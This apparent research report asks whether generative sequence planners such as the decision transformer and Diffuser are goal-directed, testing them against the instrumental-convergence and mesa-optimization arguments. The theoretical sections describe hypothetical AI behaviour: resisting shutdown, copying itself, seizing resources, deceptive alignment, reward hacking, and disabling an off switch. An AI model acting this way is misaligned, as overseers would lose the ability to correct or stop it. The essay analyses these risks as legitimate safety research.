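# Are Generative Sequence Planners Goal-Directed in the Sense Alignment Arguments Assume?

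## How generative sequence planners choose actions

A generative sequence planner chooses actions using a neural network trained to reproduce recorded sequences of states and actions, such as logs of a robot moving around. At run time, an operator requests an outcome, perhaps a high score or a place to end up. The network samples a sequence that fits the request, and the system carries out the actions in that sequence. The decision transformer, the trajectory transformer, Diffuser and Decision Diffuser established this approach in 2021 and 2022.

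How generative sequence planners choose actions bears on two well-known arguments for AI risk. The first is instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals give reason to seek the same means, such as resources or continued operation. The second concerns mesa-optimizers, which are trained networks that search for options that score well on an objective they represent internally. Both arguments are about systems that select actions for their consequences, and it is not obvious whether a model that generates a likely course of events does this. The answer depends largely on the planners' methods, which come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with acting for reward.

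### The basic terms, in a small maze

A robot moves through a small grid maze with three coins and an exit. The *state* at any moment is the square the robot is on and the coins that remain. An *action* is a move north, south, east or west. The *reward* is a number the robot receives after each move, in this example 1 for picking up a coin and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

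A run through the maze produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states, actions and rewards from start to finish. The *return* is the total reward of a trajectory, so a run that picks up two coins has a return of 2. The *return-to-go* is the reward still to come from a given step. In the two-coin run, it starts at 2, drops to 1 after the first coin and to 0 after the second.

Reinforcement learning usually searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest expected return. Generative planners come from *offline* reinforcement learning, where the designers have a fixed set of recorded trajectories and cannot collect more. Suppose the recordings show a robot wandering at random for twenty moves a run. Most runs pick up one coin or none, and a few happen to pick up all three. The distribution of these trajectories is the *behaviour prior*, and a model that has learned it will generate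 more random wandering if no return or goal is requested. *Conditioning* means restricting or reweighting the prior to trajectories that have a requested return or goal. Conditioning on a return of 3 leaves only the few runs that happened to pick up all three coins. The robot's moves in those runs are a fair guide to collecting coins, even though no recording shows a robot that was skilled at it.

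### The older recipe and its weakness

*Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control* (Janner, 2023) presents the conventional two-step method of planning with a learned model as the starting point of the field. Designers first fit a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A separate search routine then proposes sequences of actions, runs each through the model, and selects the one with the best predicted result. In the maze, the routine would test thousands of routes on the model and send the robot down the one predicted to gather the most coins.

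Such a planner is goal-directed in the plain sense that it chooses actions because of their predicted consequences for some goal, so the actions change when the goal or those consequences change. The separation also lets engineers use the same dynamics model for any number of tasks and look up the predicted outcome that led to each decision. Janner nonetheless found that the approach was rarely used with deep networks and was hard to apply to new problems without a lot of tuning.

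Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) explain in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* that strong optimizers exploit the errors of learned models. Suppose the dynamics model wrongly predicts that the robot can slip through one corner of a wall. A weak search will probably never try that corner, but a strong one will find it, because a route through the wall scores better than any route the robot can actually take. The robot then drives into the wall. Plans made this way tend to resemble adversarial examples, the inputs that people construct to fool an image classifier. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) still describe the problem in *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics*, where they call the false shortcuts "wormholes". They say this problem is why earlier planners that set subgoals before working out individual moves have relied on ready-made skills, rewards or value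 estimates to keep their plans feasible.

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *CriticJEPA*. They took a frozen dynamics model for a simulated four-legged robot in a maze and used a gradient-based optimizer to improve plans against it from 720 saved situations. They then executed the plans in the simulator to measure the true error, which is how far from the target the robot ended up. Over the first 10 optimization steps the true error fell from 25.3 to 23.0. It was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90, while the error that the model predicted kept falling. The gap between predicted and true error nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. So the later steps mostly improved the model's score without bringing the robot closer to the target. Using the same model to choose among 100 plans generated directly for the goal, with no optimization, gave a lower true error of 20.2.

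Generative planners are meant to produce plans without running an optimizer against a learned model. They do this in rather different ways, and the differences affect whether "choosing for consequences" describes them.

### The decision transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, went furthest in dropping the planning machinery. Their system uses the same kind of network as a language model, a transformer that reads a sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next from the tokens before it. Here the tokens stand for three kinds of thing, in a fixed order at every time step: the return-to-go, the state, the action. A trajectory becomes

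R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …, R_T, s_T, a_T

where R_t is the return-to-go at step t. The order is what makes the method work. Since the return-to-go comes before the action, the network learns to predict each action from, among other things, how much reward in fact followed it. In a recording the future is already known, so the designers can compute this label for every step in hindsight.

Training is ordinary supervised learning. The network receives a stretch of K time steps (30 in most of the Atari video games that Chen and colleagues used) and predicts the recorded action at each step. For continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions, averaged over the steps. For discrete actions, it is the cross-entropy, which is low when the network assigns the recorded action a high probability. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*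 (2026), a textbook, notes that there is no Bellman backup, the step in which most reinforcement learning updates its estimate of a state's value using its estimates for the states that follow.

To act, the system runs a short loop:

1. The operator sets a target return, say 3, and the program reads the starting state.
2. The transformer takes in the target and the state, and outputs an action.
3. The robot carries out the action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward.
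4. The program subtracts the reward from the target. If the robot has just picked up a coin the target falls to 2, otherwise it stays at 3.
5. The program appends the action, the new target and the new state to the sequence, drops whatever is older than K steps, and returns to step 2 until the run ends.

According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), people usually set the initial target return above the theoretical maximum to elicit the best behaviour the network can produce. The network may still not achieve the requested return, as in a gambling task described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

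The decision transformer outputs the action that tended to go with this much remaining reward from this kind of state. It does not compare actions, whereas a planner with a dynamics model would work out where a step east and a step north each lead and take the better one. It also does not predict the next state. Chen and colleagues tried training the network to predict states and returns as well, but left this out because it brought no improvement. The consequences of actions therefore affect its choices only through the labels on the training data. The method needs none of the safeguards that other offline methods use to stop an optimizer from exploiting errors in a learned score. Chen and colleagues conjecture that this is because it has no such score to optimize.

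Still, the requested return has a large effect on behaviour. In an illustrative test, Chen and colleagues trained the network on random walks through a graph, with a reward of 0 at a goal node and −1 at every other step. Conditioned on the highest possible return, the network produced shortest paths, though the data contained no expert demonstrations. A harder test has three rooms: the first holds a key, the second is empty, and the third has a door that gives a reward only if the robot picked up the key. Random behaviour succeeds 3.1% of the time. Trained on 10,000 random trajectories, the decision transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, against 1.6% for a network trained to imitate the data without return labels.

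A network that copied only the successful runs reached 95.1%. This suggests that in this task, conditioning on success has about the same effect as imitating only the successes, even though the resulting behavior looks like foresight.

This design means that a trained decision transformer has no single goal fixed by training. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) formally describes it as ideally representing a family of policies, from which the target return selects one. If the recordings cover both behaviors, the same network should avoid coins in the coin maze when given a target return of 0 about as reliably as it collects them when given a target of 3.

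### The trajectory transformer

In the same month, *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) proposed a system that looks similar but works quite differently. The trajectory transformer learns to predict the states and rewards in the record as well as the actions. It divides each continuous quantity into bins so that the quantity can serve as a token. If a state consists of N numbers and an action of M, one time step takes up N + M + 1 tokens, the last being the reward. Training maximizes the summed log-probability of all the tokens, each given everything before it. One network thus learns both how the environment responds and how the recorded robot behaved.

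The system plans with beam search, a method from language processing that builds sequences one token at a time. At each position, it considers every possible extension of the sequences it holds and keeps the B most probable. Unmodified beam search produces a probable continuation of the record, which amounts to imitation. To make the system reach a particular place, Janner and colleagues put the desired final state at the front of the sequence, so that every later prediction depends on it.

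When the aim is to maximize reward, the network is also trained to predict the return-to-go, which is the total reward still to come. It generates likely whole time steps, each with its predicted reward and return-to-go. The search instead ranks sequences of steps by the reward so far plus the predicted return-to-go, and keeps the highest. The robot executes the first action of the best sequence, observes its new state, and searches again. Most of the systems described here plan ahead, take one step and replan in this way, which control engineers call receding-horizon control.

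Janner and colleagues acknowledge that their system closely resembles older planners. It samples candidate actions, predicts their effects and picks the sequence with the most reward. But its candidates, they say, come from the network that learned which actions occur in which states, whereas a conventional optimizer may propose any action. The search therefore seldom queries the model about actions unlike those in the data, where its errors are worst. The model's predictions also degrade more slowly. For a simulated humanoid, the generated trajectories still looked like real ones after 100 steps, while the standard dynamics model tuned for comparison stayed accurate for a few dozen at most.

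Of the four designs, this one has an explicit search that ranks predicted consequences. The search is a few lines of ordinary code wrapped around the network. Arguments about mesa-optimizers depend on the network itself searching, and this code is not evidence that it does. The predicted return-to-go estimates the reward that the recorded robot would have gone on to collect, including the effects of its wandering. The planner's estimate of the far future therefore comes from the behaviour prior, and the reward it collects from that point may be quite different.

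### Diffuser

Janner came to think that transformers had largely solved prediction and that the search around them was now the limiting factor. Diffuser, which he built with Yilun Du and others, removes the separate search. They designed it so that sampling a trajectory would be nearly the same as planning one.

Diffuser is a diffusion model, the type of network used in many image generators. It treats a trajectory like an image, as a grid in which each column holds the state and action at one time step. In training, a program adds a random amount of noise to the whole grid of a recorded trajectory, and the network predicts that noise. The loss is the squared error of the prediction, ‖ε − ε_θ(τⁱ, i)‖², where ε is the noise, τⁱ the trajectory after i rounds of noising and ε_θ the network's estimate. To generate a plan, the program starts with a grid of pure noise and repeatedly removes a little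 of the noise the network estimates, until a clean trajectory remains. The experiments in *Muninn* (2026), a paper on speeding up such models, use 100 denoising steps for each plan.

Diffuser generates all the time steps of a plan together, so an early move can depend on where the plan has to end. A dynamics model instead works forward from the present. Each denoising step only makes neighbouring time steps consistent with each other, but over many steps this produces a coherent route. This gives Diffuser some capacity for *stitching*, which means joining parts of different training trajectories into a path that no single one contained. For example, after training only on straight-line paths, it produced V-shaped ones.

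So far this is sampling from the behaviour prior. A goal can enter in two ways, and Janner and colleagues write both as a reweighting of the prior:

p̃(τ) ∝ p(τ) · h(τ)

Here p(τ) is the probability of a trajectory under the model, and h(τ) expresses the request. When the request is for reward, h grows exponentially with the return. Suppose two-coin runs are ten times as common as three-coin runs in the wandering recordings. The third coin multiplies a trajectory's weight by e, about 2.7, so two-coin plans are still nearly four times as likely after reweighting. The formula gives more weight to high returns but doesn't take the maximum, and trajectories that were rare in the data stay at a disadvantage.

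In practice the reweighting happens by *guidance*, which pushes each denoising step toward samples with a high predicted return. A separate network learns to predict this return from partly noised trajectories. At every step the program computes in which direction a small change to the plan would raise the predicted return, and shifts the plan that way. The mean μ of the next sample becomes μ + αΣ∇J(μ), where J is the predicted return, Σ is the size of the noise at that step, and α sets how hard to push. This is optimization against a learned function, and in principle it can exploit the return network's errors. It is restrained because every denoising step also draws the plan toward trajectories like those in the data.

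Diffuser doesn't need a return network to plan a route to a given place. It fills in the route much as an image generator fills in the missing part of a photograph. The program sets the first column of the grid to the robot's present state and the last to the desired state, and resets both after every denoising step. The network fills in the columns between them. Guided plans also need the present state fixed, because otherwise they might begin somewhere the robot is not. The robot then takes the first action in the plan, and the procedure runs again from the new state. This is slow, so Janner and colleagues also tested adding a little noise to the previous plan and denoising it again. With a tenth of the usual number of denoising steps, performance fell only slightly.

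In three simulated mazes, Diffuser scored between 114 and 123, where 100 is a reference expert's score. The best conventional offline reinforcement learning policy scored between 35 and 59. A search routine with access to the true dynamics scored at most 33, which shows that long routes are hard to find even with a perfect model. When the goal moved at the start of every run, Diffuser did just as well without retraining, while the conventional policy's average score fell from 47 to 17.

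In the most telling result, Janner and colleagues used a trained Diffuser only as a dynamics model inside a conventional optimizer for locomotion tasks, and the combination did no better than random. Whatever planning ability Diffuser has therefore lies in generating whole trajectories, not in knowledge of the environment that any search could use. In a conventional planner, one can point to the line of code that compares the options. This result makes it harder to say where, if anywhere, Diffuser chooses between them.

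### Decision Diffuser

Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?*, kept the diffusion process and dropped the separate return network. Their Decision Diffuser trains on labelled trajectories, much as an image generator trains on captioned images. The label may be the trajectory's return, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, in which case the operator requests good behaviour by setting the label to 1.

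Labels alone gave poor results, because most of the recorded trajectories were mediocre and the samples inherited their faults. The remedy is *classifier-free guidance*. In training, the program blanks out the label in some fraction of cases, so that the network learns to estimate the noise both with a request and without. At run time it computes both estimates and combines them:

ε̂ = ε(x, ∅) + ω · (ε(x, y) − ε(x, ∅))

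where x is the noisy plan, y the request and ∅ the blank label. With ω at 0 the result is the behaviour prior, and with ω at 1 it is ordinary conditioning. Above 1 the formula exaggerates whatever distinguishes the requested trajectories from the rest. The runs in *Muninn* blank the label a quarter of the time and use a scale of 1.6.

The other change is that Decision Diffuser generates only the states, because joint forces are jerky and some actions are discrete, which makes them awkward to denoise. A second small network, the *inverse dynamics model*, takes two successive states and outputs the action that leads from one to the other. To act, the program records the present state, generates a sequence of future states consistent with the last few observed states and the request, passes the present and next states to the inverse dynamics model, executes the resulting action, and starts over.

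Decision Diffuser reverses the order of a conventional planner, which starts from actions and predicts the states that follow. It starts from a desirable-looking sequence of states, and an inverse dynamics model then works out the action that would bring about the next one. In a narrow sense, each action is chosen as a means to an end one step away, but no component scores the whole plan or compares it with an alternative. The inverse dynamics model also never receives the request, so the request doesn't affect how it matches actions to planned states.

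Ajay and colleagues also showed that requests can be combined. They trained the system on block-stacking demonstrations that each satisfied one constraint, of the form "this block above that one", and then requested several constraints together by adding the corresponding guidance terms. The system met the combined requests in 60% of stacking trials and 67% of rearrangement trials, although its training data included no demonstrations of any combination.

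On a common set of nine locomotion datasets, where 100 stands for an expert, the reported average scores are 81.8 for Decision Diffuser, 78.9 for the trajectory transformer, 75.3 for Diffuser and 74.7 for the decision transformer. The trajectory transformer, which explicitly searches over predicted rewards, scores only about four points higher than the decision transformer, which never predicts a consequence. Such benchmark scores are therefore very weak evidence about whether a planner is goal-directed.

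### Where the designs stand in 2026

Later systems have mostly varied the request or put the generator inside a larger planner. *Language Control Diffusion* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2022), an early extension, replaced the return with a written instruction. Its diffusion model generated a chain of subgoals for a simulated robot arm and a second policy carried them out, with an average success rate of 88.7%. More recently, Zhou and colleagues used diffusion only to propose states that the robot could reach within a short time, and used a search to find the long route. They tested their system on simulated navigation and object pushing, with one version planning from camera images, and compared it with Diffuser and with a planner that generates its subgoals as video. Liu and colleagues also generate plans for a goal, then use a dynamics model to choose among them. Sampling many plans and keeping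 the best restores some of the explicit selection that the first designs had removed.

A language-model agent is a chatbot-type model that takes actions through software tools. Like these planners, it first learns to continue recorded sequences, and a prompt then steers it much as a target return steers a decision transformer. But its records are mostly text with no reward attached, and developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. After that, its outputs no longer simply follow the distribution of the recorded data.

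## What the instrumental convergence and mesa-optimization arguments assume

Both arguments are older than the decision transformer and were developed with other machines in mind, such as software that rewrites its own code or a network trained by reinforcement learning. Each argument combines claims about the world with assumptions about the machine, and those assumptions determine whether the argument applies to a system that samples a likely course of events.

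### Instrumental convergence

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a short version of the paper, gives the example of a chess-playing robot. Being switched off is a very bad outcome by the standard of the robot's own goal, because it would play no more games, so a capable enough robot would resist. It would also break into other machines, copy itself and take resources, because energy, matter and computing time help with almost any goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that such a system would spread its copies out in space so that losing one matters less. Each copy would still protect itself, because it would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

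Omohundro's argument is meant to apply whether a system consists of neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. But the talk defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal. The argument covers every architecture only because this definition excludes any system that doesn't pursue a goal.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) named the instrumental convergence thesis and stated it more carefully. The thesis is that some means raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Intelligence here is roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and agents can pursue a means without one, as people do when they file tax returns. Any agent whose goal extends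 some way into the future has an instrumental reason to preserve itself, since it can do more to achieve the goal if it still exists. For software that can copy itself, the survival of one particular machine may not matter much, as long as something with the same goal continues to exist.

Together, the two versions give an argument with five premises:

1. The system has a final goal, and it chooses actions because it predicts that they will further that goal.
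2. The goal lasts, and it concerns a stretch of the future in which the system's later actions can make a difference.
3. For a wide range of goals and situations, the same few means raise the chance of success. They include continued operation, an unchanged goal and more resources.
4. The system predicts and plans well enough to discover these means, even if nobody has shown them to it.
5. Nothing in its design or its other goals gives it a stronger reason to leave them alone.

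The conclusion is that the system will probably pursue those means.

Premise 3 is about the world. Suppose the coin maze also has a charger that gives the robot twenty more moves. Extra moves help the robot collect coins, explore squares or stay close to a particular wall, so visiting the charger serves almost any goal one could have in the maze, whatever program controls the robot. The other four premises are about the program, and without them the charger's usefulness gives no reason to expect the robot to visit it.

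Writers on AI risk often leave premise 1 unstated. *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* describes a pervasive background assumption that any superintelligent agent maximizes some utility function over the long-term future. Because writers only draw inferences from this assumption, readers may not think to question it. Bostrom says that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognize their instrumental reasons, and he mainly considers agents that reason far better than any human. The planners in this report are nowhere near that level, so if they don't seek resources today, the reason could be only that they don't satisfy premise 4.

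### Mesa-optimization

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) examines what training might produce inside a network. It distinguishes what a system is optimized for from what it optimizes. A bottle cap is optimized for holding water, because a designer searched through possible shapes for one that would keep water in the bottle, but the cap doesn't optimize anything itself. The same is true of most image classifiers, which are optimized by a training algorithm instead of a designer.

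"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Because the definition depends on how a system works inside, two robots could take identical routes through every maze and only one be an optimizer, if that one searched for its routes and the other looked up stored answers.

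The definition applies to the training algorithm, which searches through possible network weights. Hubinger and colleagues call this algorithm the *base optimizer* and its criterion the *base objective*. If the network it finds is also an optimizer, they call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word they use for "below", and its search criterion the *mesa-objective*. They distinguish both objectives from the *behavioural objective*, the goal that an ideal observer would infer from the system's behaviour. Arguably everything has a behavioural objective, but it can be uninformative, as with a bottle cap, whose objective is to do whatever a bottle cap does.

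Their illustration is a robot that learns to reach the door in mazes where all the doors are red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn exactly the same reward in training. In a new maze with blue doors and some other red objects, the robot might still go to the door. It might also navigate just as skilfully to the red objects. The general argument runs as follows:

1. Training searches for a network that scores well on the base objective in the training environment.
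2. On some tasks, a network that itself searches scores well, and training finds one.
3. Nobody writes the objective of this inner search. Training keeps whichever objective led to good scores.
4. Several objectives lead to equally good scores in training and come apart elsewhere.
5. In unfamiliar situations, the network's search still works and still serves its own objective.

The network may then competently pursue something its designers never intended. Hubinger and colleagues are particularly concerned about a case in which the network learns what the base objective is and performs well on it only as a means to its own ends. They call this deceptive alignment. It combines the two arguments because good behaviour in training has become an instrumental goal.

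Premise 2 is the least certain. Hubinger and colleagues say the conditions under which training produces mesa-optimizers are very poorly understood. They mention TreeQN, a network whose engineers built in a search over a tree of possible futures, and suggest that a flexible enough network could learn something similar on its own. The trajectory transformer's beam search is also written by hand rather than learned, so the transformer and the search together are an optimizer but not an example of mesa-optimization.

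These planners also have an unusual base objective. In reinforcement learning the base objective is normally the expected return, but for a decision transformer it is the error in predicting recorded actions, and for Diffuser it is the error in predicting noise. If either network does contain a search, training selected it because it improved predictions of the recordings. The search would have to receive the operator's request as an input, whereas in the red-door case the objective is fixed in the weights.

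The definition has two weaknesses that matter when looking for search inside a network. First, what counts as an explicit representation is unclear, since nobody can say for certain what a human brain represents explicitly, if anything. Second, Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that they assume internal search brings coherent goals. They are actually worried about a system that pushes steadily toward an unsafe objective, and they don't know whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

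### Whether intelligence brings goals with it

Both arguments start from a system that has a goal. Some writers have thought that decision theory supplies one. An agent maximizes *expected utility* if it gives every outcome a number, averages the numbers for each action, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities, and takes the action with the highest average. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms chooses as if they were maximizing expected utility.

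Omohundro's talk adds that a system which fails to do so can lose resources for nothing. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy. A machine able to examine and modify itself would remove such flaws, and in the limit would behave like a rational economic agent. This is called a coherence argument. From there it seems a short step to the claim that any sufficiently intelligent machine maximizes expected utility, and so has a goal and the instrumental reasons that come with it.

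Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, rejects that step with a simple construction. For any deterministic policy at all, define a utility function over the history h so far and the next action a:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take a after h, and 0 otherwise

The policy scores 1 at every step, the most any policy can score per step, so it maximizes this utility function whatever it does. The formula needs a small change when actions affect how long a run lasts. For example, if the policy walks a robot straight to the exit of a maze, the robot could score more in total by turning back every other move and staying in the maze. Setting the utility to 0 for every step after the first departure from the policy removes that advantage.

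So saying only that a system maximizes expected utility rules out no behaviour. Shah adds that most of the axioms concern lotteries, meaning choices between uncertain outcomes. In a deterministic world they require only that preferences don't run in circles, which is very little basis for predicting danger. Shah is arguing against the claim that intelligence alone implies goals, and treats the claim that people are likely to build goal-directed systems as a separate one. Richard Ngo broadly agreed in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), though he later lost confidence in the two definitions he used there.

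*There are no coherence theorems* disputes an earlier step in the argument. A strategy is *dominated* if some other strategy is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The coherence argument requires a theorem that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies, and according to the essay, no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result assumes the axioms and doesn't establish that violating one of them puts an agent at any disadvantage.

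One reply to Shah is that training favors some utility functions over others. Reinforcement learning scores a system on later outcomes, so it selects against robots that run in circles, even though running in circles is ideal under some utility function over histories. This is a good reason to expect goals in systems trained on outcomes, but it depends mostly on the training, not the theorem. Generative planners are trained differently. Their loss rewards accurate prediction of the recordings, so if the recorded robot ran in circles, a good model of it will also generate running in circles.

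Another reply is that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour represents it as maximizing expected utility. Every system maximizes some utility function, but describing it that way is only sometimes efficient. If a robot lies on the floor and twitches, a program that predicts it by printing "twitch" over and over is much shorter than one that models the world and computes which movements would maximize some contrived utility. For a good chess program, the shorter predictor is often the one that works out which moves would help it win.

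This criterion does separate chess programs from twitching robots. It is less useful as an argument for risk, at least when "shortest" is relaxed to "best available to me". Many people's best model of their laptop is that it is trying to do something, but that doesn't make the laptop dangerous. The idea is more promising as a measurement, and later researchers have turned it into [numerical scores](#).

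Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts Shah's logic but disputes its relevance. Coherence could make goal-directed behaviour more likely without ruling out other behaviour. Pressure towards coherence might come from the system correcting its own preferences, from designers or selection processes that favour consistency, or from competition with more consistent rivals. This pressure also acts on the system's internals, so it remains even if an observer can find a utility function consistent with the behaviour.

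Grace imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for added morning classes, and then saves $1 by agreeing to go only in the evenings. The user ends up paying a dollar more than at the start for a worse membership. Although some utility function makes this sequence ideal, the program has a reason to change if it values memberships, better memberships and money but weighs them differently from one comparison to the next. Grace expects such changes to leave a system much the same, but less conflicted and less wasteful, and therefore more effective at whatever it already favoured. It would be strange for a program that valued money inconsistently to resolve the conflict by coming to value one exact sequence of gym purchases.

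Grace's *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) describes limits on the pressure toward coherence. Unless someone outside intervenes, the system must be able to detect the inconsistency, have enough at stake to care, respond to the loss by becoming more coherent, and be able to change its own preferences. The pressure may often be too weak to matter, and it may not apply at all to something without preferences. A decision transformer with fixed weights can't change itself during a run. Its designers can retrain it, but they would be correcting it to suit their own preferences, whether or not it has any.

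Ngo replies to Grace that nobody has said what these inner preferences are. He compares expected utility to the health points of characters in computer games. One can prove theorems about health points, and they are clearly related to health, but trying to maximize them would not help a doctor design an artificial liver. "Utility" may be just as unhelpful for describing what happens inside a machine.

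In their exchange under Grace's post, Grace and Shah agree more than their titles suggest. They distinguish weakly having goals, where some drive toward an outcome sometimes affects decisions, from strongly having them, where the system pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Both accept that coherence gives a weakly goal-directed system some reason to become strongly goal-directed, though the strength of that reason is unknown. Shah doubts the step from "intelligent" to "weakly has goals", and one of the doubtful cases is GPT-3, a language model trained to continue text. GPT-3 is the case closest to a generative planner, so the coherence arguments leave open the most important question about these planners, which is whether they have goals even weakly.

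### Clean and messy goal-directedness

Even a system that clearly has goals may not store them in a separate component. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* calls goal-directedness *clean* when one can divide the system into a goal and a general engine for pursuing goals, which combines a model of the world with a capacity for instrumental reasoning. Replacing the goal would then redirect the engine. In *messy* goal-directedness, behaviour comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and rules of thumb that particular situations trigger, and goals are hard to separate from beliefs or abilities.

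Humans are somewhere in between. They can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, but they also take a cookie just because they walked past the jar. Carlsmith expects varied environments to favour explicit reasoning about means, and pressure to act quickly in a narrow range of environments to favour rules of thumb. For example, a bond trader with good instincts may beat one who reasons through every trade, but then do badly in cryptocurrency, where those instincts misfire. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, adapts flexibly to its opponents in ways that help it win but is brittle in other respects.

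Messiness weakens predictions about a system, because a bundle of habits that resembles a goal in familiar conditions may resemble a different goal, or no clear goal, in new ones. A messy system can still be unsafe, since people are messy and still seek power. Carlsmith says the usual arguments assume a fairly high standard: the system must reason about means and behave competently in new situations, in the way its supposed goal would predict. Carlsmith also lists confusion about goal-directedness among the leading ways thinking about alignment might be substantially misguided.

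A decision transformer has an input for the requested return, which the operator can change at will. This input is a goal slot only if the rest of the network can work toward whatever return the operator enters. If the network has instead learned a separate set of behaviors for each range of returns in the recordings, its goal is not separate from the rest of the network.

### Five conditions

The two arguments apply to generative planners to the extent that the planners meet the following conditions.

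1. The system selects actions for their consequences. Instrumental convergence can't do without this, because the usefulness of a charger makes no difference to a system that picks its moves on other grounds. The selection may happen anywhere, so beam search around the network counts as much as a process within it. A mesa-optimizer needs slightly less to meet its definition, since it could search over outputs without predicting what they would cause. It needs to select for consequences before it can steer the world toward an unintended goal.

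2. Its choices over time serve one goal. Instrumental convergence needs this strongly, though not perfectly. Staying in operation is useful only if the system will later act for the goal it has now. A planner that receives a new target for every run might meet the condition within each run and fail it across runs, in which case it would have reason to keep going until the run ends and no longer. Mesa-optimization needs the condition too if the result is to be a steady push in one direction, and Hubinger and colleagues assume that internal search provides it.

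3. Its goal and its competence both persist in unfamiliar situations. The danger in the mesa-optimization argument depends on this almost entirely. A robot that loses its competence among blue doors bumps into walls, which is a fault of a more ordinary kind. Instrumental convergence needs persistence wherever the useful means lie outside the training data. If the recordings already show robots visiting the charger, a planner might go there by imitation, and the visit would be poor evidence that it had worked out what chargers are for.

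4. The network itself searches against an internal objective. Only mesa-optimization needs this, and it does so by definition. Behaviour alone can't establish it. Instrumental convergence makes no demand about where or how the system selects its actions.

5. The selection is strong enough to prefer unusual means. Only instrumental convergence needs this. A robot that heads for red objects instead of blue doors goes wrong using perfectly ordinary moves, whereas disabling a switch or seeking out a charger may be something that almost no recorded trajectory contains. How strong the selection must be depends on how rare the means are. A maximizer takes the charger route for the sake of a single extra coin. Under the reweighting described for Diffuser, each extra coin multiplies a plan's weight by about 2.7. If charger routes are a million times rarer in the behaviour prior than ordinary ones,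 they must bring in about 14 extra coins before the planner is as likely to choose them.

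## The case that these planners imitate and do not pursue goals

Training rewards a generative sequence planner for predicting recordings accurately, whether or not the recorded robot achieved anything. On one view, the planner therefore also imitates recordings at run time, and a request for a high return makes it imitate those in which the robot happened to do well. The robot it controls visits the charger if robots in successful runs usually did, and the charger's usefulness makes no further difference. Such a planner would not select actions for their consequences, so the instrumental convergence argument would not apply to it.

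The key-and-door test fits this view, since a network that copied only the successful runs did as well there as the decision transformer.

### Asking for a cat

In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (2022), Sam Marks made a safety case for such planners, starting with an example about generating images. Someone who wants a picture of a cat could take any image and keep changing it to raise the "cat" score from an image classifier. The result would be a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur that looks nothing like a cat but gets a very high score. Alternatively, they could train a generative model on captioned images and sample an image that would have the caption "cat". This gives a picture of an ordinary cat, because the training images with that caption show ordinary cats.

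By analogy, an agent that optimizes the world for some utility function would produce a very strange world that happens to score highly. People would rather have a normal-looking world that also scores well, and sampling might provide one. Marks's example of a sampling agent is a decision transformer trained on recordings of people playing the video game Breakout. It imitates typical play unless a high score is requested, in which case it tries to play like a person who gets one. The argument extends to any generative model that can produce whole attempts at a task, including diffusion planners.

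In Diffuser's notation, changing pixels to raise the classifier's score maximizes h(τ), the fit to the request, and ignores p(τ), the probability under the training data. Sampling instead draws outputs in proportion to the product of the two. A monstrous cat has a p close to zero, so it stays improbable unless its h is enormous.

### What the recordings pass on

Marks expects several safety benefits from this, including that training itself does no damage. A robot that learns by trial and error may knock over vases before it learns that its movements do that. A generative planner learns from existing recordings and is already fairly competent when it first moves. All offline methods share this benefit, including those that optimize strongly for reward, so it isn't evidence about whether generative planners pursue goals.

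Recordings of people also reflect values that the designers left out of the reward. If nobody in the recordings ever broke a vase, the planner is unlikely to break one, regardless of the reward function. It is also unlikely to engage in reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in how the designers measure success, if nobody in the recordings did so. But this benefit depends on who made the recordings. Marks has human demonstrators in mind, while several of the planners described earlier learned from random walks or mediocre controllers. A planner trained on random walks may bump into a vase because random walks don't avoid obstacles.

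Agents that imitate should do fewer new things, which is their most important benefit for instrumental convergence. They would miss some good strategies, but they would also be less likely to deceive people or resist being switched off. Stitching weakens this argument because a plan can be new as a whole even if every short stretch of it is familiar. Diffuser produced V-shaped paths after training on straight ones, and Decision Diffuser met combinations of constraints that no demonstration had met. Similarly, recordings of a robot walking down corridors and pressing switches contain all the pieces of a plan to walk to its own off switch and disable it.

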